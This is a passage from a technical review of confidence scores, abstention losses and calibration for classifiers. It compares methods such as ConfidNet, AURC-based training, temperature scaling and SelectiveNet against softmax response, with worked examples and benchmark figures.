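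The ranking loss trains most directly for the desired order, but it did worst and scored below softmax response on the main measure. The differences in AUROC are small. Corbière's explanation is that the true class probability gives more detailed information than a label of correct or wrong, which matters when the classifier makes few errors. Such a ranking loss learns only from pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. Moon and colleagues' records avoid that restriction because they can differ between two examples that the network now classifies correctly.

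The advantage of the true class probability is practical rather than theoretical. With unlimited data, squared error leads the confidence network to predict the average true class probability for each input:

Σ π_y q_y, summed over the classes y

where π_y is the real probability of class y and q_y is the classifier's output for it. Suppose the classifier is perfect, so that q_y = π_y. The two inputs that SelectiveNet's loss puts in the wrong order are then in the wrong order here too. The one with classes at .6 and .4 gets a score of .36 + .16 = .52, and the one with a class at .7 and six at .05 gets only .49 + .015 = .505. Cross-entropy on correct or wrong has the right ideal, since its best score is the chance of being correct, but a real network has few errors from which to learn it.

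Over five runs in the thesis, ConfidNet improved moderately on softmax response. On CIFAR-10, AURC times 1,000 fell from 12.66 ± .61 to 11.78 ± .58, and AUPR-Error improved more clearly, from .484 to .537. On CIFAR-100, AURC times 1,000 was 113.2 for softmax response, 108.5 for ConfidNet and 101.4 for Monte Carlo dropout. Most of dropout's lead over ConfidNet came from higher accuracy. After subtracting the best possible area for each error rate, dropout had 46.5 and ConfidNet 47.2.

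Since ConfidNet ends up with a second full set of layers, Corbière also compared it with an ensemble of two classifiers that uses the same amount of compute. AUROC on CIFAR-10 was .924 for ConfidNet and .923 for the ensemble, and on CIFAR-100 it was .870 for ConfidNet and .864 for the ensemble.

### Where to find the errors

The number of errors in ConfidNet's training data seems to matter more than whether the classifier has seen the images. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on the 10% of images they had kept back, which the classifier had not fitted, instead of on the classifier's training images. On MNIST, this lowered AUPR-Error from .573 to .334 for a small network. That network was more than 97% accurate, so the 6,000 held-out images contained fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, the two training sets gave almost the same AUPR-Error, .737 and .739. The CIFAR-100 network's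 accuracies quoted earlier, 95.56% on training images and 65.96% on held-out ones, imply about 2,000 errors in the 45,000 training images and 1,700 in the 5,000 held-out images.

Later tests on harder data gave mixed results. *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) trained confidence estimators on held-out images for ten classifiers per dataset. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the true class probability method lowered the average AUROC from .860, the result for plain softmax response, to .722. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it raised AUROC from .866 to .905. Because its results vary this much, the method needs a test on the user's own data before use.

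ConfidNet's scores are not designed to be probabilities of being correct. For the perfect classifier above, an answer with a score of .52 has a 60% chance of being correct. Using ConfidNet's score lowered the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 22.4% to 15.6%, but raised it on SVHN from 0.5% to 1.1%.

### Training on the risk-coverage curve

Another approach is to minimize AURC itself. Two changes turn its weighted form, with weights of −ln(1 − G(s)), into a training loss. Cross-entropy replaces the error count, and a smooth estimate replaces G(s), the share of answers with lower confidence, which otherwise changes only in jumps. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* sorts the confidences in a batch into M bins and estimates

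G(s) ≈ (1/n) · Σ h_m / (1 + e^(−(s − e_m)/ν)), summed over the bins m

Here n is the batch size, h_m is the number of answers in bin m, e_m is that bin's centre, and ν controls the smoothness. Bins below s contribute nearly all their answers, and bins above s contribute almost none. Because this estimate has a gradient, training can reduce the loss on a hard example either by improving the answer or by moving it down the ranking.

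The weight is largest for the most confident answers, where small differences in rank are mostly noise. The paper therefore also proposes a capped version, in which the weight stops increasing once confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

These weights are related to focal loss, a common variant of cross-entropy that emphasizes hard examples. If p is the probability the model gives the correct label, focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where γ is a constant. Inverse focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 + p)^γ instead, which emphasizes easy examples. The next table compares the weights for three answers, with γ = 3 and the cap at the median confidence.

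| Answer | Label probability | Share of answers with lower confidence | Focal | Inverse focal | AURC | Capped AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | .95 | 95% | .0001 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Confident and wrong | .03 | 95% | .91 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Unsure and correct | .40 | 10% | .22 | 2.7 | .11 | .21 |

The paper likens AURC to inverse focal loss because both emphasize confident answers, but this similarity holds only for correct answers. AURC gives a confident mistake the same large weight as a confident correct answer, whereas inverse focal loss gives it a small weight because the model assigns the correct label a low probability.

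For ResNet-110, the results over three runs were:

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 error rate | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 error rate | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.53% | 3.04% | 24.73% | 7.29% |
| Focal | 6.20% | 4.44% | 22.52% | 4.57% |
| Inverse focal | 6.08% | 4.80% | 22.64% | 10.90% |
| AURC | 6.95% | 2.44% | 25.67% | 5.23% |
| Capped AURC | 7.60% | 1.50% | 25.52% | 3.00% |

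The capped loss had a lower calibration error than cross-entropy for all ten combinations of dataset and network in the paper. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, it made 37% more errors than cross-entropy. Inverse focal loss had a higher calibration error than cross-entropy in all ten cases.

The paper describes focal loss as making networks overconfident and inverse focal loss as making them underconfident, but its own corrections indicate the opposite. For the network in question, the best correction after focal loss was dividing the raw outputs by 0.7, which raises the confidences, while the best after inverse focal loss was dividing them by 1.1, which lowers the confidences.

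The evaluation measures calibration and accuracy, so it does not show whether training on AURC ranks answers better than training on cross-entropy. It may not, because the weights multiply the current training losses, which shrink as the network fits its examples. SelectiveNet has the same weakness. Unlike Moon and colleagues' method, this loss keeps no record of earlier errors.

### The correctness-aware loss

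*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* proposes its own loss for learning from held-out errors. Let κ be the confidence in an answer, and let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In squared form, the correctness-aware loss is the average of

(κ − a)²

The paper derives the correctness-aware loss from calibration error. Because few answers have exactly the same confidence, it replaces the accuracy of all answers at a given confidence with the correctness of a single answer. The resulting loss rewards both calibration and giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If a model gives ten answers a confidence of .70 each and seven are correct, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is .7 × .09 + .3 × .49 = .21. Scoring the correct answers 1 and the wrong ones 0 would reduce the loss to zero.

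If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected squared loss is lowest when the model's confidence κ equals p, so minimizing it gives true probabilities that also rank answers in the right order. The paper's theoretical analysis instead uses the absolute difference |κ − a|, where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The expected value of this loss is lowest at κ = 1 whenever p is above one half, so answers with a 60% and a 99% chance of being correct would get the same score.

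The loss trains a small calibrator and leaves the classifier unchanged. For each image, the calibrator computes a temperature, a positive number that divides the classifier's raw outputs. Dividing by the temperature changes the confidence but not the predicted class. The usual correction for overconfidence uses one temperature for all images, but separate temperatures can change the ranking of the answers more.

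The paper shows how the loss differs from cross-entropy with an image of a cat, for which a classifier gave the correct class a probability of .412 and a wrong class .455. Cross-entropy falls as the probability of the correct class rises, and a low temperature raises it by taking probability from the remaining classes. This also raises the probability of the leading wrong class, so calibrating with cross-entropy increased confidence in the mistake to .538. The calibrator trained with the correctness-aware loss lowered it to .292.

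The calibrator still has to recognize likely errors. The paper gives it the classifier's outputs for rotated, grey and recoloured versions of the image, because a prediction that stays the same across these versions is more likely to be correct. The table shows the effect of these inputs separately from that of the loss.

| Calibrator | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet ECE | iWildCam AUROC | iWildCam ECE |
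|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .860 | 8.71% | .866 | 16.04% |
| Cross-entropy, original image | .867 | 5.02% | .787 | 8.73% |
| Correctness-aware, original image | .867 | 2.22% | .792 | 8.07% |
| Cross-entropy, altered images | .854 | 3.42% | .887 | 6.78% |
| Correctness-aware, altered images | .874 | 4.63% | .905 | 7.21% |

With only the original image, the correctness-aware loss and cross-entropy ranked answers almost equally well. On iWildCam, adding the altered images raised AUROC by about .1 with either loss, while changing the loss raised it by less than .02. With the altered images, the correctness-aware loss ranked answers better than cross-entropy on both datasets, but its calibration error was slightly higher.

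## Does a reject option or a good ranking give calibrated probabilities?

Neither a reject option nor a good ranking guarantees calibrated probabilities. A reject option with a fixed cost c depends only on whether an answer's probability of being correct is above 1 − c, not on its exact value. A score has to equal the true probability only if it must give the right decision at every cost. For example, if an answer has a score of .80 but only a 70% chance of being correct, the model wrongly gives it at c = .25, where the threshold is .75. A loss that trains for one cost doesn't penalize wrong decisions at other costs. The probabilities in the ideal outputs of Mozannar and Sontag's loss come from its use of cross-entropy, since the ideal outputs of a hinge loss with the same reject option contain no probabilities.

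### Order without values, and values without order

A good ranking does not fix the values either. Squaring all ten confidences from the first example keeps them in the same order:

| Measure | Original confidences | Squared confidences |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | .128 | .128 |
| AUROC | .81 | .81 |
| Mean confidence (accuracy is .70) | .827 | .707 |
| ECE, one bin | .127 | .007 |
| ECE, bins of width .1 | .199 | .226 |

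The mean confidence now almost equals the accuracy, but the squared scores are still not calibrated. The five most confident answers have a mean confidence of .90 and an accuracy of .80, while the other five have a mean confidence of .51 and an accuracy of .60, so the two gaps nearly cancel in the average. Squaring also changes decisions under Chow's rule. With c = .25, the model now declines the seventh answer, which is correct, and the total loss rises from 1.75 to 2. Moving the threshold from .75 to .75², or about .56, would restore the old decisions.

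The constant confidence of .70 is the converse case, since it is calibrated but cannot rank answers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compare the two cases in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, using two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of .95, so it has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of .5. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but gives .60 whenever it is right and .40 whenever it is wrong. It has an ECE of .40 and an AUROC of 1, and an investor who follows only its .60 predictions never makes a mistake. AURC is still lower, and therefore better, for model A (.05 against .23), because model B makes so many errors at high coverage.

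Calibration and ranking also vary independently in real networks. Galil and colleagues measured both in 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. In the DLA family, the larger and more accurate models had better AUROC but worse calibration, while in the XCiT family the larger models had worse AUROC but better calibration.

Calibration is easier to add afterwards than a good ranking. A user with labelled data can turn a ranking into probabilities by isotonic regression, which fits the outcomes as closely as possible without reversing the order. For the ten answers, it gives a confidence of 1 to the first four, .67 to the next three, .50 to the next two and 0 to the last. Each value is the share of correct answers in its group. Ten answers are far too few for these values to hold on new data, but a few thousand would do much better. A drawback is that answers within a group are now tied. A constant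 score cannot be turned into a ranking, because any function of it gives every answer the same value.

### The selective-classification gap

How much room does a better ranking leave for improvement? Rabanser and Papernot, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a model with a perfect order that puts all correct answers first. If the model is right on a share a of all inputs, the perfect order has an accuracy of 1 up to a coverage of a, and of a/c at any higher coverage c. The gap is

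Δ(c) = accuracy of the perfect order at coverage c − accuracy of the model at coverage c

For the ten answers, a = .70. At 50% coverage the gap is 1 − .80 = .20, and at 80% coverage it is .875 − .75 = .125. The average gap over all ten coverages is .063, which is the AURC minus its lowest possible value.

Bad ranking causes only part of this gap, because the perfect order relies on hindsight. If every answer has a 70% chance of being correct, no score can tell in advance which ones will be right. The ranking term therefore uses the best order that anyone could choose beforehand. Let η(x) be the probability that the model's answer to input x is correct. Let A be the set of inputs that the model answers at coverage c, and A* the equally large set with the highest values of η. Then

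ranking error = E[η(x) | x in A*] − E[η(x) | x in A]

Suppose η is .9 for half of the inputs and .5 for the rest, and the model answers a random half. Its accuracy is .70. The best order set in advance would give .90, so the ranking error is .20. The full gap is .30, since a perfect order would make no errors at this coverage. The remaining .10 is due to chance, and no ranking made in advance can remove it. Changing the confidences without changing their order leaves A the same, so it cannot reduce the ranking error.

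The paper also claims that the whole gap is at most the sum of the ranking error, the label noise among answered inputs, and an approximation error for an imperfect classifier. This is false. Suppose there are two classes, each input has label 1 with probability .3, and the model always predicts 1. At 30% coverage, the perfect order has an accuracy of 1 and the model has .30, so the gap is .70. The ranking error is 0 because all inputs are alike. The noise term is .3, the error rate of the best classifier. The approximation term is the average difference between η(x) and the probability of label 1. Both are .3, so the term is 0. The bound is therefore .3, less than half of the gap.

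The extended proof wrongly replaces the distance between the perfect order and the best advance order (.70 here) with the average difference between η and actual correctness, which is always zero. One could repair the approximation term by using the accuracy that the model loses relative to the best classifier. The noise and approximation terms would then add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so the bound would be true but uninformative.

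The terms still work as an error budget, a list of causes to check, though their total is not guaranteed. Rabanser and Papernot tested some of them on Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models, using the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The average gap fell from .107 for the 4-billion-parameter model to .082 for the stronger 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, the gap was .018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and .316 on the noisiest. The budget also includes incomplete training, changes in the data and the size of the test set, whose effect shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

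### What reduces the ranking error

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, divides all of a network's raw outputs, or logits, by a single temperature T fitted on held-out data. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, compares it on CIFAR-100 with self-adaptive training and with an ensemble of five networks:

| Network | Measure | Softmax response | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
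|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Average gap | .086 | .085 | .081 | .065 |
| Small network | ECE | 14.2% | 0.8% | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Average gap | .033 | .033 | .028 | .026 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| WideResNet-50 | Average gap | .031 | .032 | .028 | .026 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 6.6% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.0% |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error and left the gap nearly unchanged. The ensemble cut the gap by 24% on the small network and by 16% to 21% on the larger ones. Some of that reduction may come from higher accuracy, because the average gap depends on the error rate, as Galil and colleagues point out.

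Rabanser and Papernot conclude that only richer, feature-aware calibrators, which use the network's internal features as well as its confidence, meaningfully improve the ranking. Their experiments use a separate calibrator of this kind only as a diagnostic, not as the confidence score. A small network takes 512 features from a ResNet-18 and predicts whether each answer is wrong. They then compare its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, the predictor's advantage stayed close to zero during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew for softmax response and temperature scaling, but not for self-adaptive training or ensembles. On Stanford Cars, the predictor had an advantage over every method except the ensemble.

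Comparing squared errors mixes ranking with calibration. If a classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 and 70% are correct, its squared error is 0.25. A predictor that always gives a 30% chance of error has a squared error of 0.21, which is lower only because it is better calibrated, since neither one ranks the answers. ConfidNet is a more direct test of a score that uses features, and it improved the ranking only moderately on CIFAR-10.

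### Why temperature scaling can reorder answers

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order. If d is the difference between the two logits, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), and a larger d gives a higher confidence at every temperature. With more classes, the confidence depends on the leading class's distance to each rival:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−d_j/T)), summed over the rivals j

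Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes:

| Logits | Distances to the rivals | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 1 and 1 | .576 | .411 |
| 0, −.1, −3 | .1 and 3 | .512 | .428 |

A low temperature gives more weight to the closest rival, so the first input ranks higher. At a high temperature, the order is closer to a ranking by average distance, so the second input ranks higher.

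Once two confidences swap order, they can stay swapped over a range of temperatures. In the example, they cross at a temperature between 1.5 and 2, and the order is still reversed at 3. So the fact that the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures does not show that such swaps are rare, as the paper argues it does. How many pairs swap depends on the network and on how far T moves. The CIFAR-100 results show almost no effect, but some ImageNet networks behave very differently.

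### Can calibration make the ranking worse?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether calibration methods help detect errors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most of these methods were useless or harmful for this purpose. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved both AUROC and selective prediction.

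Most of the methods in the first study act during training. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value, such as 0.91, and gives the rest to the other classes. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. The table gives results for ResNet-110, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. The third column of numbers is the share of wrong answers the model accepts when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of the correct ones.

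| Training method | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 errors let through | CIFAR-100 AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.94 | .908 | 45.0% | 93.9 |
| Focal loss | 10.70 | .907 | 45.9% | 96.6 |
| Mixup | 15.05 | .869 | 41.2% | 95.0 |
| Label smoothing | 24.50 | .819 | 44.8% | 111.2 |

Label smoothing more than doubled the AURC on CIFAR-10. The differences for focal loss are small compared with the variation between runs, although on a wider network it clearly raised the AURC, from 4.89 to 6.91. The harm also depends on coverage. At the threshold in the third column, where the model answers roughly nine in ten images, models trained with label smoothing accepted no more wrong answers than those trained with cross-entropy, and models trained with mixup accepted fewer. So the harm must be among the more confident answers, where AURC puts most of its weight. This is probably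 because label smoothing pulls the confidence on all easy images towards .91, which removes differences that would have ranked them.

Zhu and colleagues instead propose training the network to reach a flat minimum, where small changes to its weights barely affect the loss. They reason that such changes should not flip an answer when the network's confidence in that class is far higher than in any other. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, combining two such techniques ranked answers better than Moon and colleagues' loss and also improved calibration. The follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), still presents the link between flatness and a wider confidence gap as a conjecture.

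The two studies therefore overlap only on temperature scaling, which did not help on the CIFAR networks of Zhu and colleagues but did on most of the ImageNet networks of Galil and colleagues. Temperature scaling can reorder answers more when there are 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet. Training probably matters too, because recent ImageNet recipes often include label smoothing and mixup. If these networks were trained that way, temperature scaling would be undoing some of the damage that Zhu and colleagues measured.

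Calibration and ranking can also improve together. In Galil and colleagues' comparison, distillation (training one network to imitate another's outputs) improved both AUROC and ECE more than any other training method.

### Repairing a poor confidence score

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested whether a user can repair the ranking of a finished network without retraining it. They took 84 ImageNet classifiers, tuned each score on 5,000 held-out images and measured the result on the other 45,000. Their most effective score subtracts the mean from the logits z and divides the largest one by the p-norm of them all:

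score = max(z − mean) / (Σ |z_j − mean|^p)^(1/p)

The user picks the p with the lowest AURC on the held-out images. The next table shows the relative AURC (0 is perfect, 1 is chance) for a recent network that ranks its answers very poorly and an older one that ranks them well.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | .440 | .184 |
| Temperature fitted for likelihood | .351 | .185 |
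| Temperature fitted for AURC | .196 | .184 |
| Difference between the two largest logits | .194 | .205 |
| Largest logit after p-normalization | .169 | .202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, temperature scaling alone removed more than half of the relative AURC when the user fitted the temperature for ranking, but only about a third as much with the usual fit for likelihood. The uncorrected network could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage. With p-normalization, it reached that rate while answering 55.3% of the images. On VGG16, no method helped, and two made the ranking worse. The user would see this on the held-out images and could keep softmax response.

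Of the 84 networks, 58 improved noticeably. They tended to be underconfident, while networks with very high confidences usually ranked their answers well already. An example shows how underconfidence can spoil the order. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes produces these outputs for two images:

| Image | Top class | Second class | Other 998 classes together | Top class at T = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
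| First | .60 | .10 | .30 | .97 |
| Second | .62 | .30 | .08 | .81 |

Softmax response ranks the second image higher, although its top class has a much stronger rival. If the .30 spread thinly over 998 classes reflects the training method rather than real doubt, this ranking is wrong. A temperature of .5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which makes the tiny ones almost vanish and reverses the ranking. Cattelan and Silva suspect that label smoothing and mixup cause such underconfidence, but they did not test this by retraining.

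Different methods worked best for ranking and for calibration. A temperature fitted to maximize likelihood gave the best calibration but only small ranking gains. Applying softmax after p-normalization gave large ranking gains and produced probabilities, but it did not significantly improve calibration and sometimes made it worse. A user who needs both good ranking and calibration can rank answers by one score, then use isotonic regression to convert that score into probabilities.

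### What each loss promises and delivers

The table compares the main losses on the three properties. "None reported" means that the papers discussed so far give no such measurement.

| Loss | How to adjust the abstention rate | Ranking in theory | Ranking as measured | Calibration in theory | Calibration as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Threshold | Best possible | Strong baseline | Exact | ECE of 2–5% on CIFAR-10 and 5–20% on CIFAR-100 |
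| Two-function hinge loss | Retrain with a new cost | None, only two values | None reported | None | None reported |
| Two-stage rejector, exponential loss | Threshold | By chance of error | None reported, but lowest abstention loss in its comparison | Recoverable | None reported |
| Added abstain score, cross-entropy | Threshold on recovered probabilities | Best possible | None reported | Recoverable | Poor estimates of an expert's accuracy |
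| SelectiveNet | Target in training, then threshold | Two groups, no order within them | Small gain on CIFAR-10, far below softmax response on CIFAR-100 | None | None reported |
| Gambler's loss | Threshold on the reserve | Correct at a payoff of 2 if the top class is above .5, can fail at higher payoffs | Small gain at high coverage | Recoverable in the same range | None reported |
| Self-adaptive training | Threshold | No guarantee | Gap on CIFAR-100 smaller by 6–15% | None | ECE on CIFAR-100 lower by 18–35% |
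| Correctness Ranking Loss | Threshold | Follows the training records | Lower AURC than cross-entropy | Sets gaps, not levels | Better than cross-entropy, still poor on CIFAR-100 |
| ConfidNet | Threshold | Can fail with more than two classes | Moderate gain on CIFAR-10 | None | Better on CIFAR-100, worse on SVHN |
| Capped AURC | Threshold | No guarantee | None reported | No guarantee | ECE of 1–2% on CIFAR-10 and 2–5% on CIFAR-100, often with more errors |
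| Correctness-aware loss, squared | Threshold | Best possible | AUROC higher by .01 to .04 | Exact | ECE roughly halved |

The theory columns describe ideal minimizers. Real networks can be far from them, as the calibration errors for cross-entropy show.

### Auditing a trained model

An audit needs labelled examples that were not used to train the model, fit a temperature or choose a threshold. It should begin by listing the number of answers, their mean confidence and their accuracy for each confidence band. Accuracy estimates are noisy in bands with few answers. If 80% of the answers in a band are correct, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 50 answers and 2 points with 400. Bands that are too wide hide calibration errors, as the example with squared confidences showed. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* cites a proof that, with unlimited data, binning can understate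 the true calibration error but never overstate it.

The next check is calibration among the answered cases only, since these are the probabilities users will see. For the squared confidences, mean confidence is within one point of accuracy over all ten answers, but it exceeds accuracy by ten points if the model answers only the top five. A model that is calibrated at every confidence level stays calibrated on the cases it answers when it abstains by a threshold on the same confidence. A separate selection head or abstain output can break this calibration, because the model may then give one answer and withhold another with the same confidence. The audit should therefore use the actual abstention rule at the threshold the user intends to apply.

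The audit should then test ranking at fixed accuracy. The simplest way is to keep the classifier's answers unchanged and compare only the scores, for example softmax response and a selection head from the same network. For classifiers with different accuracies, relative AURC and AUROC are fairer than plain AURC. Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than the smaller ViT-B/32-SAM. But with softmax response, EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half.

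AUROC and AURC can disagree even at fixed accuracy. Suppose two scores rank the same ten answers, three of which are wrong. The first score puts the wrong answers in places 2, 9 and 10, and the second puts them in places 5, 6 and 7. The first has the better AUROC, .71 against .57, but the worse AURC, .224 against .197, because of its error in second place. A user who will answer only the four most confident cases should prefer the second score, which has no errors among them. At 80% coverage the first score is better, with one error in eight answers instead of three. A user who already knows the coverage can choose the score with the lower selective risk at that coverage.

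## Does the gain come from the reject mechanism or from a better classifier?

Many papers that introduced an abstention loss compared a network trained and ranked by the new method with an ordinary network ranked by softmax response. A lower error rate could come from either the new reject output or a more accurate classifier. To separate the two, *Towards Better Selective Classification*, by Leo Feng and colleagues, trained networks with SelectiveNet, the gambler's loss and self-adaptive training, then discarded the selection head or abstain output and ranked the same networks' answers by softmax response. For the two methods with an abstain output, the softmax covered only the ordinary classes.

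### Swapping the score on ImageNet-100

At full coverage, the ordinary network was 85.68% accurate, compared with 86.23% for SelectiveNet, 86.51% for the gambler's loss and 86.40% for self-adaptive training. The table gives error rates averaged over three runs. "Own" means the network's selection head or abstain output ranks the answers, and "SR" stands for softmax response.

| Coverage | Ordinary network, SR | SelectiveNet, own | SelectiveNet, SR | Gambler's loss, own | Gambler's loss, SR | Self-adaptive training, own | Self-adaptive training, SR |
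|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.96% | 9.44% | 7.89% | 8.42% | 8.11% | 8.80% | 8.04% |
| 80% | 4.99% | 6.00% | 4.47% | 5.21% | 4.52% | 5.20% | 4.46% |
| 70% | 2.83% | 3.38% | 2.21% | 3.30% | 2.58% | 2.71% | 2.33% |
| 50% | 1.08% | 1.05% | 0.85% | 1.55% | 1.31% | 1.18% | 0.88% |
| 30% | 0.60% | 1.04% | 0.64% | 1.09% | 0.96% | 0.67% | 0.59% |
| 10% | 0.20% | 99.00% | 99.00% | 0.80% | 0.53% | 0.32% | 0.12% |

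Softmax response beat the network's own score in every comparison down to 30% coverage. At 80% coverage, it removed a quarter of SelectiveNet's errors. The ordinary network also had a lower error rate at 80% coverage than any of the three methods when each used that method's own score, although it was less accurate at full coverage. For self-adaptive training, the new loss lowered the error from 4.99% to 4.46%, but ranking by the abstain output then raised it to 5.20%, which more than cancelled the gain.

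Feng and colleagues conclude that the three methods perform well because of better classifiers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the reject outputs. The accuracy gains are only 0.55 to 0.83 percentage points, and the accuracy of the gambler's loss varied by 0.52 points between runs. SelectiveNet's 86.23% accuracy comes from the network trained to answer everything. Because SelectiveNet trains a separate network for each target coverage, this figure does not show how accurate the network tested at 80% coverage was. Higher accuracy at full coverage also did not always mean fewer errors at low coverage. At 50% coverage and below, the network trained with the gambler's loss made more errors than the ordinary one, even when softmax response ranked its answers. At 30% coverage, it made about 14 errors in 1,500 answers, compared with 9 for the ordinary network, a difference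 that could be due to chance.

CIFAR-10 is a partial exception. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 0.99% for an ordinary network, 0.85% for the gambler's loss with softmax response and 0.81% for the gambler's loss with the reserve, so most of the gain came from training. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.55%, 0.43% and 0.30%, so about half of the gain came from the reserve, a difference of nine misclassified images. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.00 for the gambler's loss at every coverage, although it describes five runs, so these figures may come from a single network.

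### Why a separate output can fail

A selection head or abstain output has its own learned weights, which can overfit the training images even when the classifier does well on new ones. The model may then accept an image on which the classifier has low confidence, or reject one that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence. Feng and colleagues show examples of both from SelectiveNet. Softmax response has no extra weights to overfit, so it avoids this problem. Mishra and colleagues responded with SYNC loss, which keeps the selection head but trains it to agree with softmax response.

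The 99% error rate in the last row of the table is no better than always guessing the same one of 100 equally common classes. Here the classifier itself had failed, so changing the score could not help. Feng and colleagues suspect that a low coverage target lets SelectiveNet ignore most training examples with little penalty. The auxiliary head only partly prevents this, because the prediction head still learns mainly from the selected examples.

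Some theory also supports the idea that better features improve selection. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) derives an error bound for selective classifiers that tightens as the features of images in the same class become more alike. This gives a reason to improve the features, but the bound does not show how much of a measured gain comes from better features.

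*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) independently found a similar pattern when it scored networks trained with the gambler's loss both by the reserve and by softmax response. The table gives AURC times 1,000 on ordinary test data. The softmax columns average 50 runs of the network with dropout. BREEDS groups ImageNet photographs into broader classes, and CAMELYON contains images of tissue samples.

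| Dataset | Ordinary network, softmax | Gambler's loss, softmax | Gambler's loss, reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 52.6 | 54.8 | 101 |
| BREEDS | 7.79 | 7.05 | 11.0 |
| CAMELYON | 6.93 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 5.29 | 5.39 |
| SVHN | 4.75 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The reserve was worse than softmax response on five of the six datasets. Dropout explains only a small part of the large gaps. On CIFAR-100, for example, dropout lowered the ordinary network's area by 3.2, while the reserve's area was 23.5 higher than softmax response's. With softmax response, the gambler's loss had a lower area than ordinary training on four datasets, though usually only slightly. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced confidence score that consistently beat softmax response across its medical datasets.

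### Making the network more confident

Feng and colleagues also propose a new loss term, which can be added to any of the three methods:

new loss = L + β · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_y log p_y

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. It is zero when the network puts all the probability on one class and largest when it spreads it evenly across classes. The weight β was 0.01 in most experiments and 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet.

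Entropy minimization comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together. An abstention loss gives little weight to examples the network declines, so they resemble unlabelled data. Minimizing the entropy of its predictions lets the network learn from these examples without their labels.

The entropy term doesn't depend on the label, so it pushes the leading class up whether that class is right or wrong, but at a weight of .01 the push is weak. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives one of them a probability of .9. If that class is correct, cross-entropy widens the gap between the two raw outputs with a strength of .1, and the entropy term adds .002. If it is wrong, cross-entropy narrows the gap with a strength of .9, and the entropy term offsets only .002 of that.

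The next table gives error rates for self-adaptive training with softmax response, without and with the entropy term. Food101 contains photographs of 101 kinds of food.

| Dataset | 100% coverage, without | 100% coverage, with | 70% coverage, without | 70% coverage, with | 50% coverage, without | 50% coverage, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 13.58% | 13.18% | 2.33% | 1.81% | 0.88% | 0.62% |
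| Food101 | 16.41% | 16.32% | 3.52% | 3.52% | 1.06% | 0.96% |
| Stanford Cars | 37.68% | 32.49% | 20.70% | 15.84% | 10.25% | 7.00% |

On Stanford Cars, the term greatly improved the classifier, and the gain at 70% coverage was about as large as the gain at full coverage. On ImageNet-100, accuracy hardly changed but the error at 70% coverage fell by a fifth, which suggests a better ranking. With the abstain output on ImageNet-100, the error at 70% coverage fell only from 2.71% to 2.61%. On Food101, the term made no difference at 70% coverage.

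The entropy term raises confidence everywhere, which could worsen calibration. Feng and colleagues do not report calibration error, and argue that a threshold works as long as the answers are ranked correctly. In theory, the harm should be tiny. With two classes and the term added to ordinary cross-entropy at β = .01, the ideal output for a class with a true probability of .898 is .900. But real networks are often overconfident already, and the entropy term makes them more so.

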